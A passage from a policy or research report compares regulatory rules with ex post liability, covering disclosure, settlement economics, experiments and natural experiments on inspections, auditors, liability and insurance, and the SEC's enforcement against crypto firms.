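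Several lawyers linked this to a 2020 ruling that Capital One, a bank, had to give its breach report to the people suing it. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the ruling, but went without them in at least three-quarters of cases afterwards. Other courts have since ruled the same way. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises two lawyers' advice that companies should assume their communications with a forensic firm are not privileged.

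The lawyers interviewed describe practices that directly harm safety. Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, partly because a company that failed to adopt one would look worse in court. They also restrict who inside the company learns the findings and refuse to share written details with insurers and regulators. Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and these lawyers may overstate the role of a ruling they dislike. Schwarcz and colleagues would make investigation materials confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return would require companies to disclose specific facts about the breach.

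### A duty to disclose product risks

Requiring disclosure has a similar drawback. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a firm that must publish whatever it learns about its product's risks with one that is allowed to keep quiet. The second firm publishes only good news. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding bad news from one that never ran a test.

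Suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The firm would earn $10 million if buyers knew the risk was low and $1.6 million if they knew it was high. Under a duty to disclose, buyers take silence to mean that the firm hasn't tested, and an untested firm earns $4.9 million. A test would raise its average profit to $5.8 million, so it would pay at most $900,000 for one. Without the duty, buyers suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, and it earns, say, $3.6 million. A test gives the firm an even chance of earning $10 million, and it can hide a bad result and still earn $3.6 million, so it would pay up to $3.2 million. The firm would therefore run a $2 million test only if disclosure were voluntary.

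Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition for deciding between them. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests and so produces more good news. This trade-off remains under negligence, because firms that take proper care don't pay for accidents and buyers still bear the risk. It disappears under strict liability, because buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. If buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, they do need to know the risk, and the firm wants to publish even bad news because careful customers reduce its liability.

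An ex ante rule can avoid the trade-off by requiring both testing and disclosure, but regulators know too little to specify every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier riders.

### Rules, standards and the decision to report

A firm must also know it has broken the law before it can report a violation, and this is easier under a precise rule. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for firms to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 for each firm to follow, while a standard costs $1 million to write and requires $100,000 of legal advice per firm. The rule is cheaper overall if it covers more than 100 firms. Some firms will skip the advice to save money, which is one reason Kaplow expects behaviour to follow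 the content of rules more closely than that of standards.

A vague standard can also discourage reporting. Suppose the earlier firm, which faces a $10 million fine if it reports and a 25 percent chance of a $50 million fine if it hides, thinks there is only an even chance that it broke the law. Hiding now costs it $6.25 million on average. If a report counts as a confession, reporting costs $10 million, so the firm hides. If it can report and still dispute whether it broke the law, reporting costs $5 million on average, so the firm reports.

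### Settling or fighting

Once a regulator brings a case, the firm compares the settlement on offer with the cost of going to court. If w is its chance of losing, J the cost of losing and C the cost of its defence, it should pay up to

w × J + C

to settle. With an even chance of losing $100 million and a $10 million defence, that is $60 million. An agency that also faces $10 million in costs and puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent should accept anything above $50 million, so the two can agree. If the agency thinks it has a 90 percent chance, it will want at least $80 million and the case goes to trial.

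Trials are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and a vague standard gives them more to disagree about. But a vague standard can also make trials more expensive, which encourages settlement, so its overall effect on how often cases go to trial is uncertain.

A firm that expects many similar cases also cares about the precedent. Suppose a win would save it $80 million in later cases and a loss would cost it an extra $20 million. The ruling is then worth $30 million to it on average, and it will pay only $30 million to settle. This may explain why Coinbase and Ripple, whose businesses depended on how the law classified crypto tokens, fought the SEC. A firm with no later cases has no such reason to fight, although LabMD, a small medical laboratory, fought the FTC for years. Agencies care about precedent too, and one that fears the loss of authority described in *Regulation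 by Enforcement* may accept less to avoid a ruling.

Long investigations can make even an innocent firm settle. A firm with a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million has an expected liability of $2 million, but if the investigation and trial would cost it another $8 million, it should pay up to $10 million to settle at once. After it has spent $6 million of the $8 million, it should pay no more than $4 million, so an agency gets its largest settlements early.

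The fair notice doctrine, which in US law comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, gives firms another reason to litigate. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals called PCBs but cancelled the company's fine because the rules had not made that reading clear enough. An agency can therefore lose a penalty but still establish what the law means for other firms.

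The defence is strongest in the first case of its kind. If it cuts the example firm's chance of losing from 50 to 30 percent, the firm will pay at most $40 million to settle, which is less than the agency's minimum of $50 million. Later defendants already have notice from the first ruling. A direct warning from the agency can also count as notice, so a firm that asks how the law applies to it may lose the defence by getting an answer. The defence often fails, as it did for the hotel company Wyndham in a data-security case.

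### Challenging the rule itself

A firm that has plainly broken a clear rule has few defenses, so litigation over ex ante rules often starts earlier and targets the rule itself. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge an FDA labelling rule before the agency had enforced it against anyone. Firms in these cases usually argue that the agency lacked authority, ignored evidence or skipped a required step. They don't have to defend their own conduct, and the court mainly reviews the agency's records rather than the firms'.

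A successful challenge can free a whole industry from the rule, so trade associations often sue on behalf of their members. If a rule would cost an industry $200 million a year, a $5 million lawsuit breaks even if it has a 2.5 percent chance of delaying the rule by one year. A firm with a tenth of the market would need a 25 percent chance if it sued alone. Challenges have become more promising since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

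### Predictions

These models predict different patterns of disclosure and litigation under the two approaches.

| | Ex ante rules | Ex post enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting violations | More reports when inspections become likelier or the discount for reporting grows | Fewer reports where they invite lawsuits or concede a disputed point of law |
| Testing for problems | Firms run the required tests; a duty to disclose discourages others | Firms test less, or write less down, when courts admit their findings as evidence |
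| Timing of litigation | Mostly between a rule's publication and its start date | After an investigation, often years after the conduct |
| Who litigates | Trade associations and large firms | Firms with the most future business at stake, while others settle |
| Change over time | Fewer challenges once courts have upheld the rule | Trials in the first cases, settlements once the law is clear |

The predictions about reporting are the hardest to test, because a rise in reports can mean that firms have become more honest or that they are breaking the law more often. A sudden change in the fine for reported violations, or in the protection for internal audits, offers a better test if the underlying risk stays the same. The models would lose support if firms reported no more violations after a large cut in that fine, or ran just as many voluntary tests after a law forced them to publish the results.

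## Experiments and natural experiments on inspections, liability and insurance

Economists can test these models when something outside a firm's control determines how many inspections or how much liability it faces. In an experiment, researchers assign firms to groups, often by lottery. In a natural experiment, a court ruling, a new law or an agency's lottery divides similar firms into two groups. If the groups were alike beforehand, a difference between them afterwards was probably caused by the change.

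### Liability in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, tested liability rules on 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students first had to earn their place by adding up two-digit numbers, so that they would treat the money in the experiment as their own. All but the two lowest scorers in each session of 32 continued.

Each student then played a firm with 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In each round the firm could pay one token to cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the savings of another student, the victim, who had either 30 or 50 tokens and could not prevent it. Students played two sets of five rounds. They learned only after each set whether they had really been the firm or the victim, so all of them made the firm's decisions.

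In some sessions the firm never owed the victim anything. In others it faced either strict liability or a negligence rule, under which it owed nothing if it had paid for the precaution in that round. A firm that cared only about money would always have invested under either liability rule and never without one.

| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted investment rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
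| Actual investment rate | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Rate when the firm could pay for all the harm | 47% | 68% | 69% |
| Rate when it could not | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Students who almost never invested | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| Students who almost always invested | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Liability raised investment by 16 to 20 percentage points, whereas the theory predicted 100. Much of the shortfall came from students who invested to protect the victim even when they were not liable. Without liability, students who described themselves as selfish invested less often than the others, but this difference disappeared once liability applied. Angelova and colleagues infer that liability mainly changed the behaviour of the selfish students. Managers spend shareholders' money and rarely meet the people their company might harm, so when nobody can sue, they may take less care than these students did.

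Angelova and colleagues estimate that students also acted against their own preference by mistake about 15 percent of the time. Even after allowing for these mistakes, only about 63 percent preferred to invest under strict liability and 69 percent under negligence. The paper gives no firm explanation for why the rest did not.

The small gap between the two liability rules could easily be due to chance, but the experiment made negligence unusually easy to apply. The computer always detected whether the firm had taken the precaution, which a real court would have to work out from evidence. There was also only one precaution, so nobody could take slightly too much or too little care. In an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), participants could choose from a range of care levels, and the two rules led to different results. Care was steady under negligence, while under strict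 liability participants spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the later ones.

The firm's ability to pay made no significant difference under either liability rule. This looks like evidence against the judgment-proof model, but in this experiment the model predicted the same thing. Under strict liability, a token spent on safety cut the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so on average it saved the firm

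0.04 × min(H, A)

tokens, where H is the victim's loss and A is what the firm had left. The precaution paid for itself if the firm stood to lose at least 25 tokens. A firm that could cover a loss of 30 tokens saved 1.2 tokens for each one it spent. A firm that faced a loss of 50 tokens couldn't cover it, but it still had 35 to 40 tokens to lose, so it saved 1.4 to 1.6. The "insolvent" firm actually had more reason to invest than the solvent one.

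A proper test would need a much poorer firm. With only 15 tokens at stake, the precaution would save an expected 0.6 tokens, less than it costs, and a selfish firm would skip it. Under negligence, the precaution would remain worthwhile at slightly lower asset levels. A careful firm owes nothing under that rule, so the precaution removes the whole 5 percent chance of having to pay and is worthwhile for any firm with at least 20 tokens. Some firms outside the laboratory are that poor, and the ability to pay does seem to matter there.

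### Inspections chosen by lottery

California chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random, which avoided the usual problem that accidents attract inspectors. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 18 percent for injury rates and 8 to 51 percent for costs.

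Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival. They had no data on safety spending, but whatever employers did to prevent injuries apparently cost too little to noticeably affect these outcomes.

The lottery chose the inspected workplaces but not the comparison group. According to a Department of Labor review published under the same title, the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Inspectors had some discretion to skip workplaces that the lottery had picked, so a few comparison firms may have been skipped for a reason. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, and the department, which includes OSHA, rated the causal evidence as moderate.

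The same three researchers later studied a federal OSHA programme covering workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average. OSHA chose at random which of many of these workplaces to inspect, and the rest of that group served as a control. The study included 13,251 workplaces in draws from 2001 to 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) by 3 percent over that year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces, where the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time.

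*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the OSHA lottery, estimating that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that OSHA inspected 24 percent of the unselected workplaces within the following three years, which makes a simple comparison understate the effect. The foundation's figure doesn't correct for this, while the researchers' working paper tries to. But the researchers had committed in advance to the calculation behind the foundation's smaller figure, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable method.

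An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the smaller estimate and $1,400 on the larger one. These figures exclude what employers spent.

These studies measure how much inspections add to rules that already apply to everyone. They miss any general deterrence, since the uninspected workplaces also knew an inspector might come. They also can't show how many people would have been hurt without the rules.

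Random inspections also differ from those regulators normally carry out. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest.

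Using a simulation based on the experiment's results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution by three times more than the same number of random ones. The regulator did well even though it knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted that inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The effect of a random inspection therefore probably understates the effect of a well-targeted one.

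### Who pays the auditor

Private auditors can give a regulator some of the information it lacks if they tell the truth. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when somebody else assigned and paid the auditors.

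Under the usual arrangement, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. The independent auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed their audits on false readings. The plants then cut their emissions. Duflo and colleagues conclude in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, an evaluation report on the same experiment, that letting a plant choose and pay its auditor encourages corruption.

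Both groups of plants faced the same pollution limits. In the self-reporting model's terms, the reform raised d, the chance that the regulator learns of a violation, and that was enough to make plants pollute less. This is good evidence that a strict rule can be weak in practice because of who checks compliance. The same problem could affect the assessors that firms hire under FTC orders and the auditors of AI companies. However, the experiment covered emissions, which can be measured. An auditor who has to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate could be independent and still misjudge them.

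### When the parent company no longer has to pay

A 1998 Supreme Court decision created a natural experiment on judgment-proof firms. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the US government can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, even long after a site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, and some cost far more. The government made claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion against Asarco, but both went bankrupt and it recovered only a fraction.

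Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, which may have few assets. Before 1998, federal courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay instead. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Others required proof that the parent had abused the corporate structure, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, making a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate structure or had operated the polluting plant itself.

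Suppose a subsidiary has $10 million of assets and might cause a $43 million clean-up. If the parent has to cover the shortfall, a precaution that cuts the chance of the clean-up by ten percentage points is worth $4.3 million to the corporate group. If the parent is protected, the group can lose only the subsidiary's $10 million, and the same precaution is worth $1 million. A precaution costing $2 million would therefore be worth buying before the decision, when the parent was liable, but not after it.

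In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the decision gave parent companies new liability protection with plants in regions where it changed little. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, averaging 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a problem at one company or a new rule on one chemical should not distort the results.

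In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to report that they had reduced pollution by changing their equipment or production process. Plants reported such changes for only about one in twenty of the chemicals they used each year, so the drop was less than one percentage point. Steps that are probably cheaper, such as better record-keeping, continued as before. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took fewer precautions, not because they produced more.

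The changes were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof model predicts, and in companies that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. They were also larger where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Share prices of the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1 percent around the court hearing, apparently because investors understood that the decision was worth money to them.

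Companies report these emissions themselves, but they face penalties for false reports and not for high emissions, which removes one motive to lie. An EPA audit also found that most industries' figures were within 3 percent of its own estimates. A harder problem is that the decision may also have changed the agency's behaviour. Once the agency could no longer collect from the parent, it had less reason to pursue a nearly insolvent subsidiary, so some plants may have expected fewer claims as well as smaller ones.

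Throughout this period, a separate federal law regulated how working plants handled hazardous waste. Pollution still rose when liability weakened, so these ex ante rules evidently did not prevent all the pollution that liability had prevented. This fits the theoretical case for using both rules and liability, although Akey and Appel did not test the effect of weakening the rules while keeping liability in place.

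### Making firms insure against the harm

Logue proposed compulsory insurance for judgment-proof firms. This requirement is an ex ante rule, but it prescribes no precautions and is meant to make ex post liability effective.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private coverage for environmental damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. According to an American Economic Association summary of research on the law, insurers based each firm's premium on its ability to pay for damage and its safety record. Small firms would be expected to react most, because bankruptcy had protected them most from having to pay for damage.

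Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative records to study an insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas firms to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Under the requirement, small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

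An insurance requirement can make an industry safer even if no firm spends more on precautions, because business moves to firms that were already careful. This shift is good for the public, but it makes a fall in accidents weak evidence that firms invested more in safety. It also differs from the overcautious withdrawal that Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry about, in which court errors drive out firms whose products are worth having.

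The required cover must also be large enough, because a firm that has to guarantee only a small fraction of the harm is still judgment-proof for most of it. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the United States has more than 2 million unplugged oil and gas wells, many of which leak. In 15 states, companies had set aside less than 2 percent of the projected clean-up cost.

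Underground fuel tanks provide a second test. In 1988, the EPA adopted rules that set technical standards for the tanks and required owners to report and correct leaks. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, owners also had to show that they could pay for a leak, usually with at least $1 million of private insurance or through a comparable state fund.

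Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, argue that neither standard approach suited these tanks. Fines after a leak did little to deter small firms, which could declare bankruptcy. Firms also ignored required precautions because agencies couldn't afford to monitor every owner. An insurer that checks a tank before covering it could solve both problems. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes in *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* how the economists tested this by comparing Michigan, which chose compulsory insurance, with Illinois and Indiana, where the state stayed in charge.

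In a companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) followed individual fuel facilities over 14 years. They estimate that ending a state fund and switching to private insurance reduced costly leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, the switch prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million, or about $130,000 per leak. They attribute the reduction to insurers' prices, which gave owners a reason to close or replace risky tanks before they leaked.

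Tank owners had to be able to pay for a leak in either case, so the 20 percent is an estimate of the effect of basing the price of cover on risk, not of the effect of insurance compared with no insurance or with technical standards. The effect depends on insurers being able to tell a risky tank from a safe one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes cases in which insurers instead charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to hide information that might lead to liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and is generally optimistic about compulsory cover, but finds less scope for it to improve safety where accidents are small or mainly hurt a firm's own customers.

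### When liability moves to a supplier

If the firm that caused a harm can't pay, victims may sue somebody who can. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how such lawsuits affected medical implants in the United States. After a maker of defective jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by restricting sales to implant makers, because those sales brought in very little revenue and now carried a large legal risk.

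Patenting of new implants then fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices, which is close to the withdrawal that Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model predicts. Patenting of the materials themselves did not fall significantly, since the suppliers had many other customers. Patent counts don't show whether the implants that remained on the market became safer.

### Publicity and notification laws

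Publicity can punish a firm without any change in fines or damages. In the study of OSHA press releases described earlier, Johnson found that after the agency publicised a penalty, other workplaces nearby had fewer injuries as well as fewer violations, which makes it less likely that they had only corrected their paperwork. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about their own workers' reactions. If so, a press release may have less effect in an industry where the people at risk have no dealings with the firm.

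By 2014, 47 US states had data-breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. Lawmakers hoped that the prospect of sending those notices would persuade companies to protect the data better. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when states passed their laws to estimate that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

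That fall need not have come from better security. Someone who receives a letter can freeze their credit or close an account, which prevents fraud even if the company does nothing. The company can also spend its money after the breach instead of before it. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, model this choice. In a simplified form of their model, the firm minimises

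c(x) + p(x) × L,

where c(x) is the cost of preventing breaches, p(x) is the chance of one, and L is everything a breach would cost the firm: the investigation, lost reputation, customers' claims, and its own efforts to limit the damage.

Suppose better security costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a breach from 10 to 5 percent. It is worth buying if L, the firm's total loss from a breach, is more than $20 million. A notification law that raises L from $10 million to $25 million would therefore make the firm invest. But if the firm can spend $3 million on credit monitoring, call centres and public relations after a breach to reduce its other losses from $25 million to $15 million, L is only $18 million and it won't buy the better security. The law then leads the firm to spend more after a breach, but not more on preventing one. Customers may still benefit, since some of these measures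 also prevent fraud.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured security investment more directly, using the age of the software on companies' web servers. Old versions often have known security flaws, so updating them is a basic precaution that outsiders can observe. Notification laws led firms to run only slightly newer software, though firms may have invested more in parts of their security that outsiders can't see. Together with the identity-theft estimate, this result suggests that notification laws protect customers partly by warning them and only partly by changing what companies do beforehand.

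### Investment, harm and the missing comparison

Few of these researchers could observe safety investment. Most measured harm or compliance, so readers have to infer that firms did something to prevent harm.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Investment observed | Harm or compliance observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Liability rule | Payments for a precaution | None; the accident odds were fixed |
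| Levine and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues | Inspections | None | Injuries |
| Duflo and colleagues, on inspections | Number of inspections | None directly | Compliance with pollution limits |
| Duflo and colleagues, on auditors | Who assigned and paid the auditor | None directly | Emissions and false reports |
| Akey and Appel | Parent company's liability | Reported changes to equipment and processes | Toxic emissions |
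| Boomhower | Insurance requirement | None directly | Environmental records and production |
| Yin, Kunreuther and White | Private insurance or a state fund | Closing and replacing tanks | Leaks |
| Galasso and Luo | Suppliers' liability | None; patents measure innovation | None |
| Johnson, on press releases | Publicity | None directly | Violations and injuries |
| Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti | Notification law | None | Identity theft |
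| Murciano-Goroff | Notification law | Age of server software | None |

Even the direct measures of safety investment are limited. Akey and Appel observe whether a plant changed its equipment but not how much it spent, and the students in Jena were the only subjects whose full safety budgets researchers could see.

None of these studies compared firms subject to a rule with similar firms subject to liability instead. The inspection studies varied how strictly an agency enforced the same rules, and the Superfund study varied liability but not the rules. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther come closest, since they assess fines, required precautions and insurance for the same fuel tanks, but the 20 percent reduction they measured comes from comparing two ways of paying for leaks. The 9 percent fall in injuries after a random inspection and the 5 to 9 percent rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* can't be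 used to rank rules against liability, because they measure different harms in different industries and nobody knows what change in liability would be equivalent to one inspection. Angelova and colleagues suggested adapting their experiment to compare regulation with liability directly.

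## SEC enforcement against crypto firms: court records and market data

The SEC's cases against crypto firms are the best-known recent example of regulation by enforcement. Several defendants fought for years, so the cases are a good test of the theory about litigation. They are a weaker test of safety investment, because the SEC accused most of these defendants of failing to register, not of losing or stealing customers' money.

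### When a token sale is an investment contract

A company that offers securities to the US public must register the offering with the SEC and disclose its finances, business and management, unless an exemption applies. A platform where people trade securities must register too. Whether these duties apply to a token usually depends on the *Howey* test for an investment contract. The defendant in *Howey* sold strips of a Florida orange grove together with contracts to tend the trees and share the profits. The arrangement as a whole was a security, even though the land and the oranges weren't.

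Suppose a startup sells $10 million of tokens to fund a network and tells buyers that the tokens will rise in value once the network is running. That sale fairly easily meets the *Howey* test for an investment contract. Two years later, a stranger buys one of the tokens on an exchange. It is much harder to say whether resales like this, which crypto exchanges depend on, involve investment contracts, because the money goes to another trader and the buyer may never have seen the startup's promises.

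The SEC has since acknowledged that courts and regulators disagreed about how to apply *Howey* to tokens, particularly in resales. It did so in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The agency also confirmed there that an investment contract requires a "common enterprise" under *Howey*, although some earlier SEC statements had suggested otherwise.

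### From the DAO report to the exchange cases

Liftik (2024) testified to a House subcommittee, in *Dazed and Confused*, that the SEC's first crypto cases, from 2013, were ordinary investment frauds that happened to involve bitcoin. Liftik is a former SEC deputy chief of staff who now defends firms against the agency.

The SEC turned to the tokens themselves in July 2017, with a report on The DAO, an investment fund run by software. The DAO had sold tokens in exchange for about $150 million worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, and a hacker had diverted roughly a third of it. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities but charged nobody, so other firms had a warning before the first penalties.

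The SEC then brought cases over initial coin offerings, in which a firm sells new tokens to fund a project. In December 2017 Munchee, the maker of a restaurant-review app, stopped its offering and returned the money after SEC staff contacted it, and paid no penalty. The SEC later sued larger issuers, including Kik, Telegram and Ripple, and accused Ripple of raising $1.3 billion without registering. In 2023 it sued the trading platforms Bittrex, Binance, Coinbase and Kraken.

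*Regulation by Enforcement* counts about 140 SEC actions against crypto firms by mid-2023, around 30 percent of them since late 2021. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 46 new actions in 2023 and 33 in 2024. One case accounts for most of the money in penalties. In 2024 Terraform Labs, whose tokens had collapsed two years earlier, agreed to pay about $4.5 billion after a jury found it liable for fraud. But Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC agreed to let other creditors collect first. Because the largest penalty fell on a firm that couldn't pay it, the total amount of penalties is a poor measure of deterrence.

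The cases also covered very different kinds of conduct.

| Type of case | What the SEC alleged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Selling tokens or running a platform without registering | Kik, Telegram, Ripple, LBRY, Coinbase |
| Fraud | Lying to investors | Terraform, many small coin offerings |
| Customer assets | Misusing customers' money or mixing it with other funds | FTX, part of the Binance case |

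### Did firms know the law?

Critics argue that firms could not tell whether the securities laws applied to them, and that those willing to comply had no practical way to do so. Schulp (2024), in *Dazed and Confused*, testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute at the same hearing, gives examples of requirements that do not fit crypto. Registration forms require balance sheets and cash flows, which reveal little about shared software, but do not cover what determines the supply of tokens or who can change the code. A registered exchange may list only securities, and only broker-dealers may trade on it, so a platform where the public traded directly would have had to rebuild its business to register.

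Liftik describes firms that tried to comply. Some sold tokens under existing exemptions for private and foreign offerings, then struggled to stop buyers from reselling too early. Others responded to a 2018 speech and 2019 guidance from SEC staff, which suggested that a sufficiently decentralised network might fall outside the law. These firms finished their software before selling tokens and gave token holders votes over how to run it. The SEC's later leadership gave little weight to decentralisation. Liftik's clients have an obvious interest in this account. If it is right, the SEC's signals made firms spend money, but much of it went on legal structure rather than on protecting customers.

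The SEC replied that the law was clear and firms chose not to follow it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Enforcement Chief Speaks on Enforcing the Federal Securities Laws* reproduces a speech from early 2023 by Gurbir Grewal, then the agency's enforcement director. Grewal noted that courts had applied the *Howey* test to whiskey, pay phones and chinchillas, and argued that every lawyer in the crypto industry knew it. He said federal courts had sided with the SEC every time they had needed to decide whether a crypto offering involved securities. Several courts had also rejected the fair notice defence.

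That record ended in July 2023 with the first major ruling in the Ripple case. Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law by selling about $728 million of its token, XRP, directly to institutions, and she rejected its fair notice defence for those sales. But she held that Ripple's sales on exchanges were lawful, because buyers there couldn't know whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader. Within three weeks another judge in the same court, hearing the Terraform case, declined to distinguish between institutional buyers and buyers on exchanges.

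In 2024 Judge Torres fined Ripple $125 million, after the SEC had asked for almost $2 billion in total. Ripple's chief executive had predicted that its defence would cost $200 million, more than the fine. The settlement model can explain this legal spending, but none of it was an investment in safety.

The rulings suggest that each side was right about different firms. A company that promised profits to the buyers of an unfinished token in 2018 had reasonable notice, since the DAO report had explained how the SEC would analyse the sale. An exchange had much less guidance on which of its listed tokens were securities.

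*Regulation by Enforcement* offers a way to judge the SEC's choice between rulemaking and enforcement. An agency is less clearly free to make policy through cases when they replace rulemaking than when they fill gaps in existing rules. Cases are most useful against fast-moving harm, but they reach only some firms, and the agency decides with less information than it would have in rulemaking.

By these criteria, the early cases against coin offerings are easier to defend than the later ones against exchanges. The market for new coins grew within months, so a rule would have come too late. By 2023 the SEC had studied crypto for a decade, and its suits against exchanges raised a general question that a rule could have addressed for all exchanges. Commissioner Hester Peirce made this point by calculating that, at the pace of enforcement in early 2023, the agency would have needed about 400 years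 to get through all the tokens that were allegedly securities. Her calculation appears in the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026).

The SEC did propose some rules during this period. One, described in its *Supplemental Information and Reopening of Comment Period*, would have brought more crypto trading systems within the definition of an exchange. It applied to systems that trade "crypto asset securities", so a platform would still have had to work out which tokens qualified.

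### Coinbase's petition and the change of course

Firms had been asking the SEC for crypto rules since March 2017. In July 2022 Coinbase, the largest US exchange, petitioned for rules on how to identify and trade digital securities. It went to court in April 2023 to force an answer, and the SEC sued it that June. The SEC denied the petition in December.

In January 2025, two and a half years after Coinbase asked the SEC to write rules for crypto, the Third Circuit federal appeals court found that the agency had not properly explained its refusal. The court ordered the SEC to give better reasons but declined to make it write rules. In a separate opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas doubted that the SEC's approach gave firms fair notice.

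Coinbase gained far more from the election than from the ruling. A week after the ruling, the SEC's new acting chairman set up a task force to clarify the law. In February 2025 the agency dropped its case against Coinbase, and the Kraken and Binance cases soon followed. In August the SEC and Ripple abandoned their appeals, which left Ripple's $125 million fine in place.

The SEC said it was dropping the Coinbase case to help reform its policy and not because of the merits, so the dismissal doesn't settle whether Coinbase broke the law. It may still weaken deterrence, because Coinbase fought the case and paid no penalty, while Kraken had paid $30 million in 2023 to settle an earlier case over staking, a service that pays customers for committing their tokens to help run a network.

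Galle warns that companies may lobby to cancel a penalty before it is due, and this history fits that warning. Crypto companies, with Coinbase and Ripple among the largest donors, gave well over $100 million to political committees for the 2024 elections. Nobody can show that the donations caused the dismissals. But a firm that expects the next election to end its case will discount the penalty, whether or not donations are the reason.

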